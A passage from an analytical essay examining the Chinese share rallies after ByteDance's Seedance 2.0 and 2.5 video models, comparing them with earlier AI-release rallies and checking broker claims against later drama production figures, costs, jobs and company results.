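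For the time being, platforms were returning some of this money to attract dramas. Zhang and colleagues list Douyin's offer of 90% to 95% of net revenue to rights owners, and shares of up to 90% at Kuaishou and 100% at iQiyi. Such terms may not last once a platform has all the dramas it needs. The video platform Bilibili also offered to cover 30% to 100% of production costs. Where a platform pays the whole cost, cheaper production saves money for the platform, not the producer.

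The model's seller could keep more by raising its price. Competition limits this, and by late May Wallstreetcn's *Research* (2026) described ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba and many specialist companies fighting over the market. Model fees were also small to begin with. Kuaishou expected Kling to bring in about 1 billion yuan in 2025 from all its users worldwide, according to Zhang and colleagues, while Chinese comic dramas alone were a 16.8-billion-yuan market. Companies that bought access to video models in bulk and resold it looked more vulnerable. The Bank of China Securities strategists warned that these resellers' business would suffer if customers preferred Seedance 2.0 to all other models.

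If owners of novels receive a percentage of revenue, they earn more as a group only if viewers spend more or producers agree to a higher percentage. Suppose the owner in the example receives 10%. Before AI, the owner gets 12 from the single drama. Afterwards, the owner gets 4 from each of three dramas earning 40, which is again 12 in total. One owner can still gain at the expense of others by getting more of its catalogue filmed.

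The owner of a famous novel can charge more for the rights. If an adaptation is sure to earn 120 however many other dramas appear, a producer with costs of 30 can pay an extra 70 for the rights and still make the old profit of 20. Competing producers would bid up the price until nearly the whole saving went to the novel's owner. This only works if the owner can stop others from using the characters without paying, as Disney was trying to do.

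Viewers will probably also get a good part of the saving. They get more dramas, and Zheshang expected the industry to move from paid dramas to free ones with advertising. Based on these arguments, I would expect platforms, viewers and the owners of a few famous stories to gain more than ordinary producers, but brokers recommended all the listed groups at once.

### What would justify the gains

Su and Zhou, Fang, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhu did not estimate how much extra profit Seedance 2.0 would bring to any one company. The conditions for a lasting gain differed for each group of shares.

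| Companies | What would have to be true | What was known in February |
|---|---|---|
| Web-novel owners, such as iReader | Producers pay more for these particular novels | Popular stories produced most hits, but other novels were plentiful |
| Drama producers, such as Huace | Costs fall faster than revenue per drama, and stay ahead for years | Few companies had a return above 1.2 on paid comic dramas |
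| Film studios, such as Enlight | AI footage is good enough for cinemas, and audiences pay as much to see it | The model suited phones better than cinema screens |
| Cinema chains, such as Wanda | AI leads to films that bring more people to cinemas | Zhu noted that other entertainment was drawing audiences away |
| Listed platforms, such as Kuaishou | Advertising grows faster than payments to producers, and users don't leave for ByteDance | Platforms were still competing with generous terms |
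| Owners and managers of licensed material, such as Visual China and Vobile | Courts or contracts make AI developers pay | Disney had one agreement, tied to an investment |
| Computing suppliers, such as Cambricon | Usable video output grows more than 4.5-fold | AI comic dramas were growing rapidly from a tiny base |
| Games companies, such as Perfect World | AI video cuts the cost of games, and not just of their trailers | The strategists saw no direct effect yet on the core of game development |

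The condition for cinema chains is the hardest to accept, because a chain depends on ticket sales and doesn't pay for a film's effects. Stock News reported that Galaxy Securities nonetheless recommended leading chains, partly because it expected AI video to help film and cinema in the long run.

The case for drama producers is more plausible at lower share prices. Huace's shares rose 26% in two days, from 8.92 yuan before the launch to 11.23 on 10 February. At an unchanged price-earnings ratio, its expected profits also had to rise by 26%. By 13 February the shares had fallen to 9.44 yuan, which required a rise of only 6%. Huace makes more than 80 short dramas a year, so it might manage that even if it kept only a small part of the saving.

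Fang's table gives COL's market value on 6 February as 21.4 billion yuan, and two rises by the daily limit added 9.4 billion. At the media sector's price-earnings ratio of almost 50, COL would have to earn another 190 million yuan a year to justify the increase. Zhang and colleagues reported that the company planned to make 1,000 comic dramas in 2026. If the extra profit came only from these, each would have to earn 190,000 yuan after all costs, about twice what a 100-minute AI comic drama cost to produce.

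Comic dramas wouldn't have to supply all of the profit at once, because COL also makes live-action dramas for overseas viewers and the profit could arrive after 2026. But analysts' average forecast for the whole company's 2026 profit, which Fang took from the data company Wind, was only about 66 million yuan. The same forecasts implied a loss of about 200 million yuan for 2025, less than a third of the loss COL later reported.

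## How shares reacted to other AI releases

Before Seedance 2.0, Chinese investors had bought groups of AI-themed shares in much the same way after the releases of ChatGPT, OpenAI's video model Sora and DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese language model. Some of these shares more than doubled in eight trading sessions, although the companies had little or no business with the model's developer. Several then fell by the daily limit. AI releases have also made shares fall, usually those of companies that sell something the new model could replace.

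| Release | Start of the Chinese rally | Example | Rise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 30 January 2023 | Hanwang, text recognition | 113% in eight sessions | Fell, recovered by 2 March, then fell 10% in a day |
| Sora, 16 February 2024 | 19 February 2024 | Huayang Lianzhong, marketing | 115% in eight sessions | The company warned of a sharp correction |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Late January 2025 | Montnets, business messaging | 114% in eight sessions | Limit-down in the next two sessions |
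| Seedance 2.0, 7 February 2026 | 9 February 2026 | Decai, building decoration | 46% in four sessions | Trailed the index by 20% over three sessions |
| Seedance 2.5, 31 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | COL Group, web novels | 20% in one session | Media led all sectors in the next session |

The three rises of about 114% are so similar because of the daily price limit. Main-board shares can rise by at most 10% a day, apart from rounding, which compounds to 114% over eight sessions. The size of these rallies therefore mostly reflects how many days they lasted.

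### ChatGPT shares in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but the Chinese rally began two months later, in the first session after the Lunar New Year holiday. An event study that started on the release date would have missed it.

Feng's *Is ChatGPT chatting up the Chinese stock market?* reports that Hanwang's shares rose by the daily limit six trading days in a row, gaining 77%. In reply to questions from the Shenzhen exchange, the company said the shares had risen 93.32% by 8 February. It measured from the close on 30 January, which leaves out the first of the limit rises. Measured from before the holiday, the gain was 113%. Hanwang expected a loss of 98 to 140 million yuan for 2022. Language technology was only part of its text-data business, which supplied 13% of revenue in the first half of that year.

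On the evening of 8 February 2023, the Shanghai exchange wrote to two other companies, Haitian Ruisheng, which sells training data, and CloudWalk, which develops AI. Both shares had more than doubled in eight sessions, according to *ChatGPT还能炒吗* (2023), and Haitian was trading at 330 times its earnings. Both companies replied that their business had no connection with ChatGPT. CloudWalk fell as much as 14.2% the next day and closed 9.3% lower, according to Liao's *Chinese AI Firms Cloudwalk, Haitian Plunge* (2023). The companies' statements may not have been the only cause, because the Securities Times warned against ChatGPT stocks in a front-page editorial the same day, according to Reuters' *Chinese state media, AI companies warn of risks in ChatGPT stock frenzy* (2023).

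Hanwang's shares fell nearly 6% on Friday 10 February, after the company listed its risks and disclosed that several major shareholders had sold shares, Kitco (2023) reported. They then recovered to close at about 39.11 yuan on 2 March, compared with 35.59 on 8 February, judging by the 133.62% gain that Hanwang gave in a second reply to the exchange. The exchange questioned the company again on 2 March, and the next day the shares fell by the 10% limit to 35.20 yuan. In May they beat the index by 23% over three sessions, according to a notice from Hanwang.

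Stock market fads like this predate generative AI. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT fervor is so hot that Chinese firms call for caution* (2023) described earlier rushes into blockchain shares and into makers of meat substitutes, which had hardly any market in China.

### Sora shares in February 2024

Sora is the closest precedent, because it also generates video and investors bought some of the same shares. OpenAI presented it during the 2024 Lunar New Year holiday. On 19 February, the first trading day after the holiday, COL Group rose 20% and Shanghai Film 10%, the same as their gains on the first day after Seedance 2.0. Finet attributed gains in a wider group of technology shares to Sora, and gains in film and media shares to record holiday ticket sales of more than 8 billion yuan. The film season makes the cause of the 2024 media rally as uncertain as that of the 2026 rally.

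Producers could not use Sora, however, because OpenAI had put 48 demonstration videos on its website but had not opened the model to the public. Users were already making clips with Seedance 2.0 when its rally began. COL's first-day gain in 2026 is hard to read as an estimate of what the company would save, because a rise of the same size had followed the Sora demonstrations, although the price limit hides any difference in demand above 20%.

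The brokers' reasoning was also two years old by then. The day before trading resumed in 2024, Luo, Chen and Lu told clients in *OpenAI 正式推出 Sora，模型表现亮眼* (2024) that Sora could sharply lower the cost of making content. Later that month, Zhu named Enlight Media in *新质生产力有望推动TMT再下一城* (2024) as a company that could produce more animated films, and expected new business for several book publishers. Investors who accepted this reasoning in 2024 had already paid more for shares because they expected cheaper video. They could reasonably bid the shares up again for the same reason in 2026 only if they had lost faith in the meantime, or if Seedance 2.0 was better than they had expected.

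Marketing and software companies also rose by the limit (Zhang and Fan, *Chinese AI Stocks Jump by Limit After OpenAI Debuts Text-to-Video Model*, 2024). Over the week, the computer sector gained 12.33% and the CSI 300 3.71% (Minsheng Securities, *Sora 将创造多少算力需求？*, 2024).

Some companies encouraged investors' interest in Sora. The software company Sinodata announced on 21 February that it would get priority access to the model once it was available through Microsoft, and its shares rose by the daily limit. The Shenzhen exchange asked what this access meant, but the shares opened at the limit again the next day, according to TechNode's *Sinodata shares max out second day after announcing priority access* (2024). On the exchange's question-and-answer site for investors, the printing company Donggang said it was looking into combining Sora with virtual reality, and Shifeng Culture said it expected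 to use such tools for game openings and advertisements, according to *颠覆性、里程碑、加速器？Sora概念股还能狂飙多久？* (2024). These answers committed the companies to little more than exploring the technology.

Huayang Lianzhong was more candid, announcing after eight limit-ups that its main business did not involve Sora and that it did no basic AI research (Zhitong Finance, 2024). Its shares had outperformed those of most companies that could name a use for the model, as Decai's did two years later.

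### DeepSeek shares in early 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, just before another Lunar New Year holiday. An index of DeepSeek-themed shares rose 29.77% in three sessions afterwards, according to *DeepSeek成“最靓的仔”* (2025), and more than 20 companies published notices of abnormal fluctuations in their shares between 10 and 12 February.

The data company Merit Interactive had one of the weakest connections to DeepSeek. Merit said in a notice on 5 February that a major shareholder of DeepSeek's affiliate had once belonged to Merit's founding team. Merit owned no part of DeepSeek and had sold it no data. Its shares still beat the index by more than 100 percentage points over seven sessions from 21 January to 6 February, according to its next notice.

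Merit published a third notice on 10 February, and its shares again beat the index by more than 30 percentage points from 17 to 19 February. In its next notice, the company added that it had not yet signed any contract for products based on DeepSeek's open model. CloudWalk's shares fell immediately after a similar denial in 2023, but iReader's kept rising in 2026 after it disclosed how little revenue it earned from AI. A warning is evidently not enough to stop such a rally, perhaps because many buyers already know that the company's link to the theme is weak.

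QingCloud, a cloud company, rose by its 20% limit six times in a row from 5 to 12 February, nearly tripling. The company said in a notice that its products used DeepSeek's model, but that it had no agreement with DeepSeek and saw no real effect on its main business. Two related shareholders finished selling 2% of the company on the last day of that run. They received an average of about 54 yuan a share over three months, based on the amounts in uSMART (2025). QingCloud's price just before the holiday works out at about 34 yuan, so they probably sold a good part of that 2% during the rally, much as ByteDance's subsidiary did with its iReader shares.

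Some shares in the group began to fall within two weeks. After rising by the daily limit eight times, Montnets fell by the limit twice, which cut its gain from 114% to 73%. uSMART counted more than 20 DeepSeek-themed companies whose large shareholders or executives had announced plans to sell shares. Merit was still rising that week, so the group moved in different directions after first rising together, as the Seedance shares later did.

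Sharp rises followed by sudden falls therefore look normal for AI-themed shares on the mainland, but the falls have not always led to lasting losses. Montnets was still far above its starting price after twice falling by the daily limit, and Hanwang rose again after its first fall. Decai's fall in February 2026 fits the pattern, but the earlier cases give no firm rule for how much of its gain a share eventually loses.

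### When AI releases made shares fall

DeepSeek's R1 model lifted Chinese software shares but caused the American chipmaker Nvidia's shares to fall 17% in one session. Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* compares the closing prices of 24 and 27 January 2025. An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1%, while Alibaba gained 2.9%. Investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips, because DeepSeek reported very low training costs and charged less than a twentieth of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview, a comparable reasoning model.

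That conclusion proved wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly use of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Cheaper AI led customers to use far more of it. Drama producers can hardly count on similar growth, because viewers have limited time, whereas software can process a hundred times as much text as before.

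Taboga's other case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026 at prices closer to those of the leading American models. This time the shares of Chinese rivals fell most. Between 15 and 17 July Zhipu fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models, each lost little more than 1% at most. Taboga argues that Alibaba and Tencent fell less because they also own the platforms and customer relationships through which they can earn money from AI, whoever has the best model. But companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also selling chip shares and reacting to war news, so Taboga does not claim that the models caused the moves.

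Shares in established American companies have also fallen after AI releases. Shares in Chegg, which sells homework help to students, fell more than 40% after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Boardwalk Empire* (2024). In the weeks around the Seedance 2.0 rally, American software and media shares fell after new AI products came out, because investors feared the products would do work that these companies charge for.

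Shares in Chinese drama companies may have risen on news that could equally have threatened them because investors saw the companies as buyers of video production, who gain when it gets cheaper. Chegg, by contrast, sold what ChatGPT gave away. If so, the direction of the move depends on whether a company buys or sells what the AI can produce. The reaction to Kimi K3 supports this explanation, because investors marked down Chinese companies as soon as the new model competed with what they sold. So does Visual China's fall by the daily limit on 24 February, since AI can replace stock photographs, although many other media shares fell that day.

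Seedance 2.0 can lower a drama producer's animation costs, but its competitors can use the same model. Investors on 9 and 10 February seem to have priced in the savings and ignored the competition. Trading conditions may have encouraged this, because short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall, is much harder on the mainland than in New York. Mainland investors who expect a company to lose therefore mostly avoid its shares rather than bet against them.

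Investors also change their minds about which companies will benefit from AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*, many at first thought generative AI would probably hurt Alphabet, Google's parent, but its shares later joined the rally.

### Seedance 2.5 and the rallies of August 2026

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which makes longer clips, on Friday 31 July 2026. COL Group's shares rose by the 20% daily limit that day, and 中金在线's *从“技术奇观”到“日均1300部”，AI短剧百亿赛道大爆发* (2026) reported gains for all 53 companies in its AI-video group. Shares linked to ChatGPT, Sora, DeepSeek and Seedance 2.0 had all rallied within a few weeks of the Lunar New Year, so the July release might have shown whether a new model could move these shares at another time of year.

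Nearly 4,700 mainland shares, about 86% of the total, rose that day, and the ChiNext index gained 3.06%, according to TMTPost's *A股收评：创业板指涨3.06%，AI应用方向全面走强*. ChiNext and the STAR 50 had each lost more than 20% in July, as Du (2026) reported in *A股7月收官！双创指数本月跌幅超20%*, so a rebound was likely even without ByteDance.

Securities Times' *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* reported the Seedance 2.5 announcement at 1.03 p.m., three minutes into the afternoon session. Shares that had risen by the daily limit before lunch cannot have been reacting to it, unless word had leaked. 中金在线 attributed the gains to several hit AI dramas instead, including one with more than 200 million views. DeepSeek also opened a new model to public testing that day.

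Monday 3 August is easier to interpret. Media gained 2.6%, more than any other sector, while the Shanghai Composite fell 0.59% and the STAR 50 lost 5.08%, according to *8.3收盘：个股普涨时代？* by the market blogger 彬哥投资 (2026). Investors were moving money out of chip shares that day and evidently preferred media to most of the alternatives. Seedance 2.5 may have been one reason. AVIC Securities' *7月月报* (2026) also mentioned better films and dramas, improving video models and relatively low share prices.

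A research note summarised in 中财网's *Seedance 2.5发布驱动AI视频内容时代* (2026) recommended COL, China Literature, Enlight, Huace and Huanrui Century. Brokers had also named these companies in February, but the reasoning had since changed. The note described the supply of AI comic dramas as saturated and forecast that Seedance 2.5 would help mainly with animation, films and games.

Many of the same shares jumped on 31 August without the release of a new model. 金融界's *A股短剧互动游戏概念股集体拉升，中文在线、芒果超媒、荣信文化20CM涨停* (2026) reported that COL rose 20%, Huace more than 14%, and iReader, Bona and Huanrui 10% each. The trigger was a 30-episode drama made partly with AI, which Mango TV was to begin showing that evening. Mango's listed company also rose 20%, which makes some sense because its own platform had the series. The other companies rose because investors now trade them as a group on almost any good news about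 AI video. That weakens the case for treating the February rise as investors' judgment of Seedance 2.0 in particular.

### Studies of many companies at once

Famous rallies are a biased sample because people remember them for their size. Borri and colleagues listed 65 AI releases, few of which are known for setting off a rally in China. Kling 3.0 did not set off a rally either. Studies that include companies whose shares barely moved better show the usual effect, which is much smaller.

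In the best-known study, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang estimated how much of the work done by each American company's employees generative AI could do, then ranked the companies. Buying the most exposed fifth and selling short the least exposed fifth would have earned about 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. A later version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (2024), puts the return at 0.44% a day. According to an earlier draft, the whole market fell by over 4% in those weeks, so the most exposed companies did not necessarily rise. But their lead over the least exposed companies lasted, unlike the moves in CloudWalk and Montnets shares, which quickly reversed. UCLA Anderson Review put the lead at 9% after four months.

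The gain was larger at companies with more data of their own. Hiring and profits after ChatGPT's release also suggested that companies were replacing labour with AI, which supports the idea that investors reward lower costs. However, the paper separates this effect from AI's effect on a company's products, which is the greater worry for drama producers.

Borri and colleagues tested 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Before each one, they sorted American shares by how closely their returns had followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks. The shares that had followed AI use most closely did better around the releases than those that had followed it least. The longest period they examined ended five trading days after the release, so the test could not detect a later reversal.

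In *A trillion dollars race*, Pietrzak studied US-listed companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023. Technology companies consistently gained, while financial and energy companies faced greater risks. Companies chose whether to mention ChatGPT, and those with good news had more reason to.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in March 2023 is a rare test of how shares react when a country loses access to an AI product. *Boardwalk Empire* reports that Italian shares lost 1.3% over three days and 1.8% over five, relative to similar European companies. These losses seem large for a whole stock market to suffer because of one chatbot, and other Italian news may have contributed.

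Yijing Chen's thesis is still the closest work on A-shares. In it, a few shares with large gains accounted for most of the average gain. If model releases follow the same pattern, a typical company on a list of AI shares would barely beat the market, and Hanwang, Montnets and COL would be exceptions.

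## What happened to production, profits and share prices afterwards

Nearly 550,000 short dramas came out in China between January and October 2026, and producers made more than 94% of them with AI, according to the official count in TMTPost's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* (2026). But among the companies whose shares jumped in February, iReader and COL Group were still making losses, Huanrui Century's loss had grown, and by August China Literature's shares had fallen more than 40% from their mid-February price.

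### Costs and production times

In the China Securities Journal article *AI重塑短剧制作模式*, Liu Yingjie (刘英杰, 2026) collected the figures circulating in early April. The table also includes two figures from November.

| Measure | Without AI, or earlier | With AI, or later | Source | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 50,000–100,000 yuan | Under 5,000 yuan | Trade report for the first quarter of 2026, in Liu | Industry estimate |
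| Production time | 2–4 weeks | 3–7 days | Same trade report | Industry estimate |
| Cost per minute | Tens of thousands of yuan | 1,000–2,500 yuan | Unnamed industry data, in Liu | Estimate |
| Cost per minute, lifelike AI drama | – | 800–1,000 yuan | TMTPost, November 2026 | Estimate, no source given |
| Lifelike AI titles in the top 100 comic dramas | 7% in January 2025 | 38% in January 2026 | DataEye, in Liu | Count from a ranking |
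| Lifelike AI dramas' share of short-drama views | – | Nearly 30%, holiday period to 18 February 2026 | DataEye, in Liu | Tracking data |
| AI titles' share of new micro-dramas | – | Over 94%, January to October 2026 | Regulator, in TMTPost | Official count |

The first row implies that AI saves at least 90%, but its filming cost looks high. According to TMTPost, a whole filmed short drama cost 500,000 to 1 million yuan in 2023. If it had 80 episodes, each cost about 6,250 to 12,500 yuan, and an AI episode at 5,000 yuan would save only 20% to 60%. Filming may have become more expensive since then, and the trade report may describe better-funded productions. Either way, the saving depends heavily on which kind of filmed drama AI replaces.

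It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from Seedance 2.0. The November estimate of 800 to 1,000 yuan a minute matches the one Guosen Securities' analysts gave for AI comic dramas early in the year. Lifelike characters are harder to generate than cartoon ones, so the technology may have improved even though the estimates are the same. But these figures don't show a second large fall in costs after February.

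The viewing figures mostly cover work made with older tools. DataEye's January ranking was complete before ByteDance let anyone use Seedance 2.0, and the holiday figure ends 11 days after testing began. A team that finishes an episode in three days could have released something by then, but such releases can't have accounted for much of short dramas' 8.67 billion holiday views. Lifelike AI dramas were already popular when investors bought the shares.

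Brokers had been right to expect far fewer wasted clips, at least for phone dramas. In cinema, however, the makers of the AI film Hell Grind generated more than 16,000 clips for its first 22 minutes and kept 253 shots, according to Shixiang (市象, 2026) in *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？*. That is about 63 clips per shot, compared with 1.1 if 90% of clips were usable. The two figures measure different things, because directors also reject technically sound clips, for instance when an actor looks bored, though the studio still has to pay for them.

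Shixiang also interviewed Cao Yun, who works at a company in Hangzhou that wanted to make an AI film for cinemas. After half a year it had about 20 minutes. Characters and rooms changed between shots, and a prompt that worked in a cheap low-resolution test could give a different result in the expensive high-resolution version. The company lowered its target from 4K to 1080p. One company's difficulties prove little about the technology's limits, but investors had bid up cinema and film shares by the daily limit in February as if such films were close.

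### Too many dramas

Douyin added 221,900 AI dramas and comic dramas in the first half of 2026, TMTPost reports, or more than 1,200 a day. That is roughly seven times the daily rate in 2025, when it added about 60,900 comic dramas by Zheshang Securities' count, or 167 a day. The 2026 figure covers a broader category, because it includes AI dramas with lifelike characters.

Audiences could not grow as fast as the number of titles. Even if DataEye's 2026 forecasts for comic-drama users and revenue came true, a sevenfold rise in titles would leave a third as many users and a fifth as much revenue per title. In the hypothetical example used earlier to test the brokers' reasoning, a fourfold increase in dramas eliminated the profit.

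The official count implies about 517,000 AI titles in ten months. If each had cost 80,000 yuan, the lower end of Guosen's estimate for a 100-minute AI comic drama, producers would have spent about 41 billion yuan. DataEye forecast total comic-drama revenue of 24 billion yuan for 2026. That forecast excludes revenue from lifelike AI dramas, so the comparison is rough, but a great many of these titles must have been very cheap to make or unprofitable.

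By 3 August a broker's note summarised by 中财网 had reported that a smaller share of AI comic dramas were becoming hits and that supply was saturated, but it gave no numbers. China Literature (2026) states in its half-year results that the share of its AI titles with over a million views was five times the industry average. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the industry average was at most 20%. At least four in five AI titles across the industry therefore did not pass a million views, a modest number on platforms where a hit gets hundreds of millions.

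Contract producers came under financial pressure first. Xiao Yu, who works for a small contractor in Zhengzhou, told Shixiang that the company now received about 500 yuan a minute for work of the same quality that used to earn 1,000 or more. The company was fourth in a chain of subcontractors, so the firms above it had already taken their cut. Even so, 500 yuan is well below TMTPost's estimate of the normal cost of making a minute.

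In April, Yang Aili, an analyst at CSC Financial, had expected producers' margins to widen because Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu were launching separate comic-drama apps and offering producers better revenue shares and more promotion, Liu reported. Margins may have widened for producers who sell directly to a platform and whose dramas it rates highly, but contractors paid by the minute get no share of the revenue. Some platforms grade finished dramas and give the better ones a larger share and more exposure, according to Shixiang.

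Regulation may have stopped or delayed some dramas, but it did little to limit supply. From 1 April the broadcasting regulator included AI comic dramas in its classification system for the first time, and producers had to register each drama before releasing it. Liu thought the rule would help listed companies by removing poor-quality competitors. But Douyin averaged 1,200 new titles a day over a period that included three months under the rule, and AI titles still dominated the national count in October.

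### Work for actors and crews

An actor who had appeared in several hit short dramas told Liu that he had hardly any time to rest in 2025 but that his schedule had clearly emptied in 2026. One actor can lose work for many reasons, but the release figures suggest that the loss of work was widespread. If AI titles made up more than 94% of the 550,000 micro-dramas released by October, fewer than 33,000 were made without AI, or 3,300 a month. iReader's annual summary for 2025 (iReader, 2026) cites an industry white paper that counted more than 140,000 vertical short dramas released between January and August 2025, or 17,500 a month.

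Some of those 2025 dramas were also AI productions, and the white paper and the regulator may count titles differently, so the fall of about 80% is only a rough estimate. But the counts would have to differ by a factor of five for filming to have held steady.

Production of long television dramas also fell. The four largest long-video platforms started shooting 28 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 53 in the same quarter of 2024, according to TMTPost. Seedance 2.0 can't have caused much of this decline, because producers plan long dramas many months ahead, the model was available for only the last seven weeks of the quarter, and the platforms' revenue had been falling since 2024. AI short dramas may have contributed by drawing viewers away.

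AI production created some jobs, but they were not secure. Xiao Yu's company dismissed almost ten people in one week while hiring others, because it wanted staff who wasted fewer clips. Cao Yun's company gave employees a fixed allowance of computing and marked them down if they exceeded it or failed to produce usable shots. TMTPost describes teams of four or five people who can make 80 episodes in five days. Even with half a million titles, such teams may employ fewer people in total than the film crews they replaced, and hardly any actors.

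iReader planned to reduce labour outside production as well. Its plan for 2026, published with the annual results, was to use small teams with AI agents in place of labour-intensive operations, from making dramas to buying advertisements. The plan contains no job numbers.

### What ByteDance earned, and Seedance 2.5

A week after its release, Seedance 2.0 was in such demand that users were waiting more than ten hours, Zimu AI (字母AI, 2026) reported in *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*. Rumours then spread that the model was bringing in over 1 billion yuan a month at a gross margin of 70%. In June, Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, told reporters that all the circulating figures were wrong and too high.

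The denial sets only an upper limit on the figures. Tan also had a reason to play them down, since customers who believe a supplier keeps 70% will ask for lower prices. But the rumour was doubtful even without the denial. A billion yuan a month would be half of DataEye's forecast for the entire comic-drama market, although Seedance also has customers in advertising and industry. Kling brought in about 140 million yuan in December 2025, and Seedance could have brought in several times that and still less than the rumoured billion.

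It is unclear whether ByteDance made a profit on the model. Tan described its prices as low. Zimu AI gives 0.016 yuan a second for the cheap Mini version, or about 1 yuan a minute, but TMTPost puts entry-level prices in tenths of a yuan per second, so a decimal point may be misplaced. Zimu AI also estimates that computing for a 30-second clip in 4K costs tens of yuan or even more than 100. If so, ByteDance could easily lose money on such clips. But the Zimu AI article gets costs wrong elsewhere, putting a single token of generated text at several hundredths of a yuan, which is far too high.

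ByteDance also earned money from the dramas themselves. It sells advertising on its free short-drama app, Hongguo, regardless of who makes the dramas. Hongguo had 168 million daily users in July 2026, compared with 155 million for iQiyi, Tencent Video, Youku and Mango TV combined, according to Nomura research cited by TMTPost. Total time spent on Hongguo rose 157% in a year and fell by between 24% and 47% on the four long-video platforms. Hongguo also shows filmed dramas, so AI does not account for all of this growth.

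iQiyi, by contrast, had revenue of 12.5 billion yuan in the first half and a net loss of 582 million. Its revenue had already fallen 8% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Seedance 2.0 arrived in the middle of this decline, and iQiyi was itself promoting an AI production tool that used Jimeng and Kling among other models.

According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the July update, Seedance 2.5, generates up to 30 seconds at a time, twice as much as its predecessor, and accepts up to 30 reference images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. Users can place plain grey 3D models in a scene to fix the positions of actors and cameras before Seedance fills in the rest. They can also change one object or a few seconds of a finished clip, whereas earlier tools usually had to regenerate the whole clip.

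That last feature matters more as clips get longer. If 85% of 15-second clips are usable and the next 15 seconds are just as likely to go wrong, only 72% of 30-second clips are usable, and each failure wastes twice as much video. A producer then has to generate 83 seconds of video for every finished minute, instead of 71. Longer clips save money only if the new model makes fewer mistakes, if users can repair the mistakes, or if the work saved on joining clips is worth more than the extra video costs.

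Shixiang reports that many short-drama makers found Seedance 2.5 too slow and expensive. Xiao Yu's company used it for the shots most likely to impress a client, such as a character's first close-up, and used Seedance 2.0 or something cheaper for the rest. Staff at Cao Yun's company went back to 2.0 altogether. The older model filled in what a vague prompt left out, while 2.5 followed instructions more literally. Employees lost pay for wasted clips, so they could not afford to learn 2.5 by trial and error.

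Xiao Yu complained of rising model costs, while TMTPost reported that the price per second had fallen sharply within a year. Both can be right, because the price of a given quality fell, but clients who had seen better pictures stopped accepting that quality, so the contractor had to buy the newer model. Clients got better-looking dramas for less money, but the contractor's saving lasted only until the next model was released.

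Better pictures did not guarantee an audience either. The first season of the AI drama 被裁掉的女孩 (The Girl Who Was Laid Off) had more than 300 million views on Douyin. Its director had written drama for years, and the team used a fairly basic tool. The second season used Seedance 2.5, and viewers complained that the plot was weaker and the characters looked more artificial. The team was also working faster to keep up with the first season's popularity, and the rush probably did more harm than the change of model.

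### Company results

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue, yuan | Change from a year earlier | Net profit or loss, yuan | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COL Group | First quarter | 310 million | +33% | −46 million | −88 million |
| iReader | First half | 1,784 million | +17% | About −53 million (estimate) | −160 million |
| China Literature | First half | 3,531 million | +11% | +135 million | +850 million |
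| Huanrui Century | First half | 248 million | +25% | −144 million | −6 million |

Revenue rose at all four companies. Several of the profit changes in the table are misleading because they had little to do with AI.

China Literature gives the clearest figure for the new business. Its short dramas and AI-animated dramas brought in more than 430 million yuan, 12% of total revenue. The company describes this as an increase of 2.3 times. The gain was about 240 million yuan if revenue from these dramas rose to 2.3 times the earlier level, or about 300 million if it rose by 2.3 times that level. The total combines filmed and AI dramas, and neither kind was negligible. China Literature launched more than 90 short dramas in the half-year and had 46 AI titles with over 100 million views each.

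Some of this revenue replaced older revenue. Income from reading on the company's own platforms fell by 123 million yuan. China Literature attributes the fall mainly to an increase in free reading under competitive pressure, and to its own decision to promote short dramas and AI dramas instead of novels on its services inside WeChat. But adaptations could also help the original novels. The AI drama 三千庇护 (Three Thousand Shelters) passed 3 billion views, and the novel it was based on entered the top ten on the company's bestseller list.

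China Literature's profit collapsed mostly because a subsidiary had to pay 300 million yuan in back taxes and surcharges, and because the previous year's profit had included a 512-million-yuan gain on an investment. Excluding one-off items but not the tax bill, profit fell from 508 million yuan to 259 million. Excluding the tax bill as well, it rose 10% to 559 million. Adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation were almost flat, at 384 million yuan compared with 387 million. The drama business grew rapidly, but so did spending on production and promotion, and little of the growth reached profit.

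iReader's loss for the half-year can be estimated from its balance sheet. Net assets fell by 53 million yuan between December and June, according to iReader's half-year summary (2026), and the company paid no dividend for 2025. Barring other changes in equity, the fall equals the loss. A year earlier the loss was 160 million yuan, so iReader improved by around 107 million in six months. In February its share price had risen enough to require about 96 million yuan of extra profit a year, at the media sector's high price-earnings ratio.

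The improvement was large enough, but it began before Seedance 2.0. iReader had already made a profit of 40 million yuan in the last quarter of 2025. It then lost 34 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report, and roughly 19 million in the second. Revenue growth slowed from 24% in the first quarter to 12% in the second, when it should have been speeding up if the new model was transforming the business.

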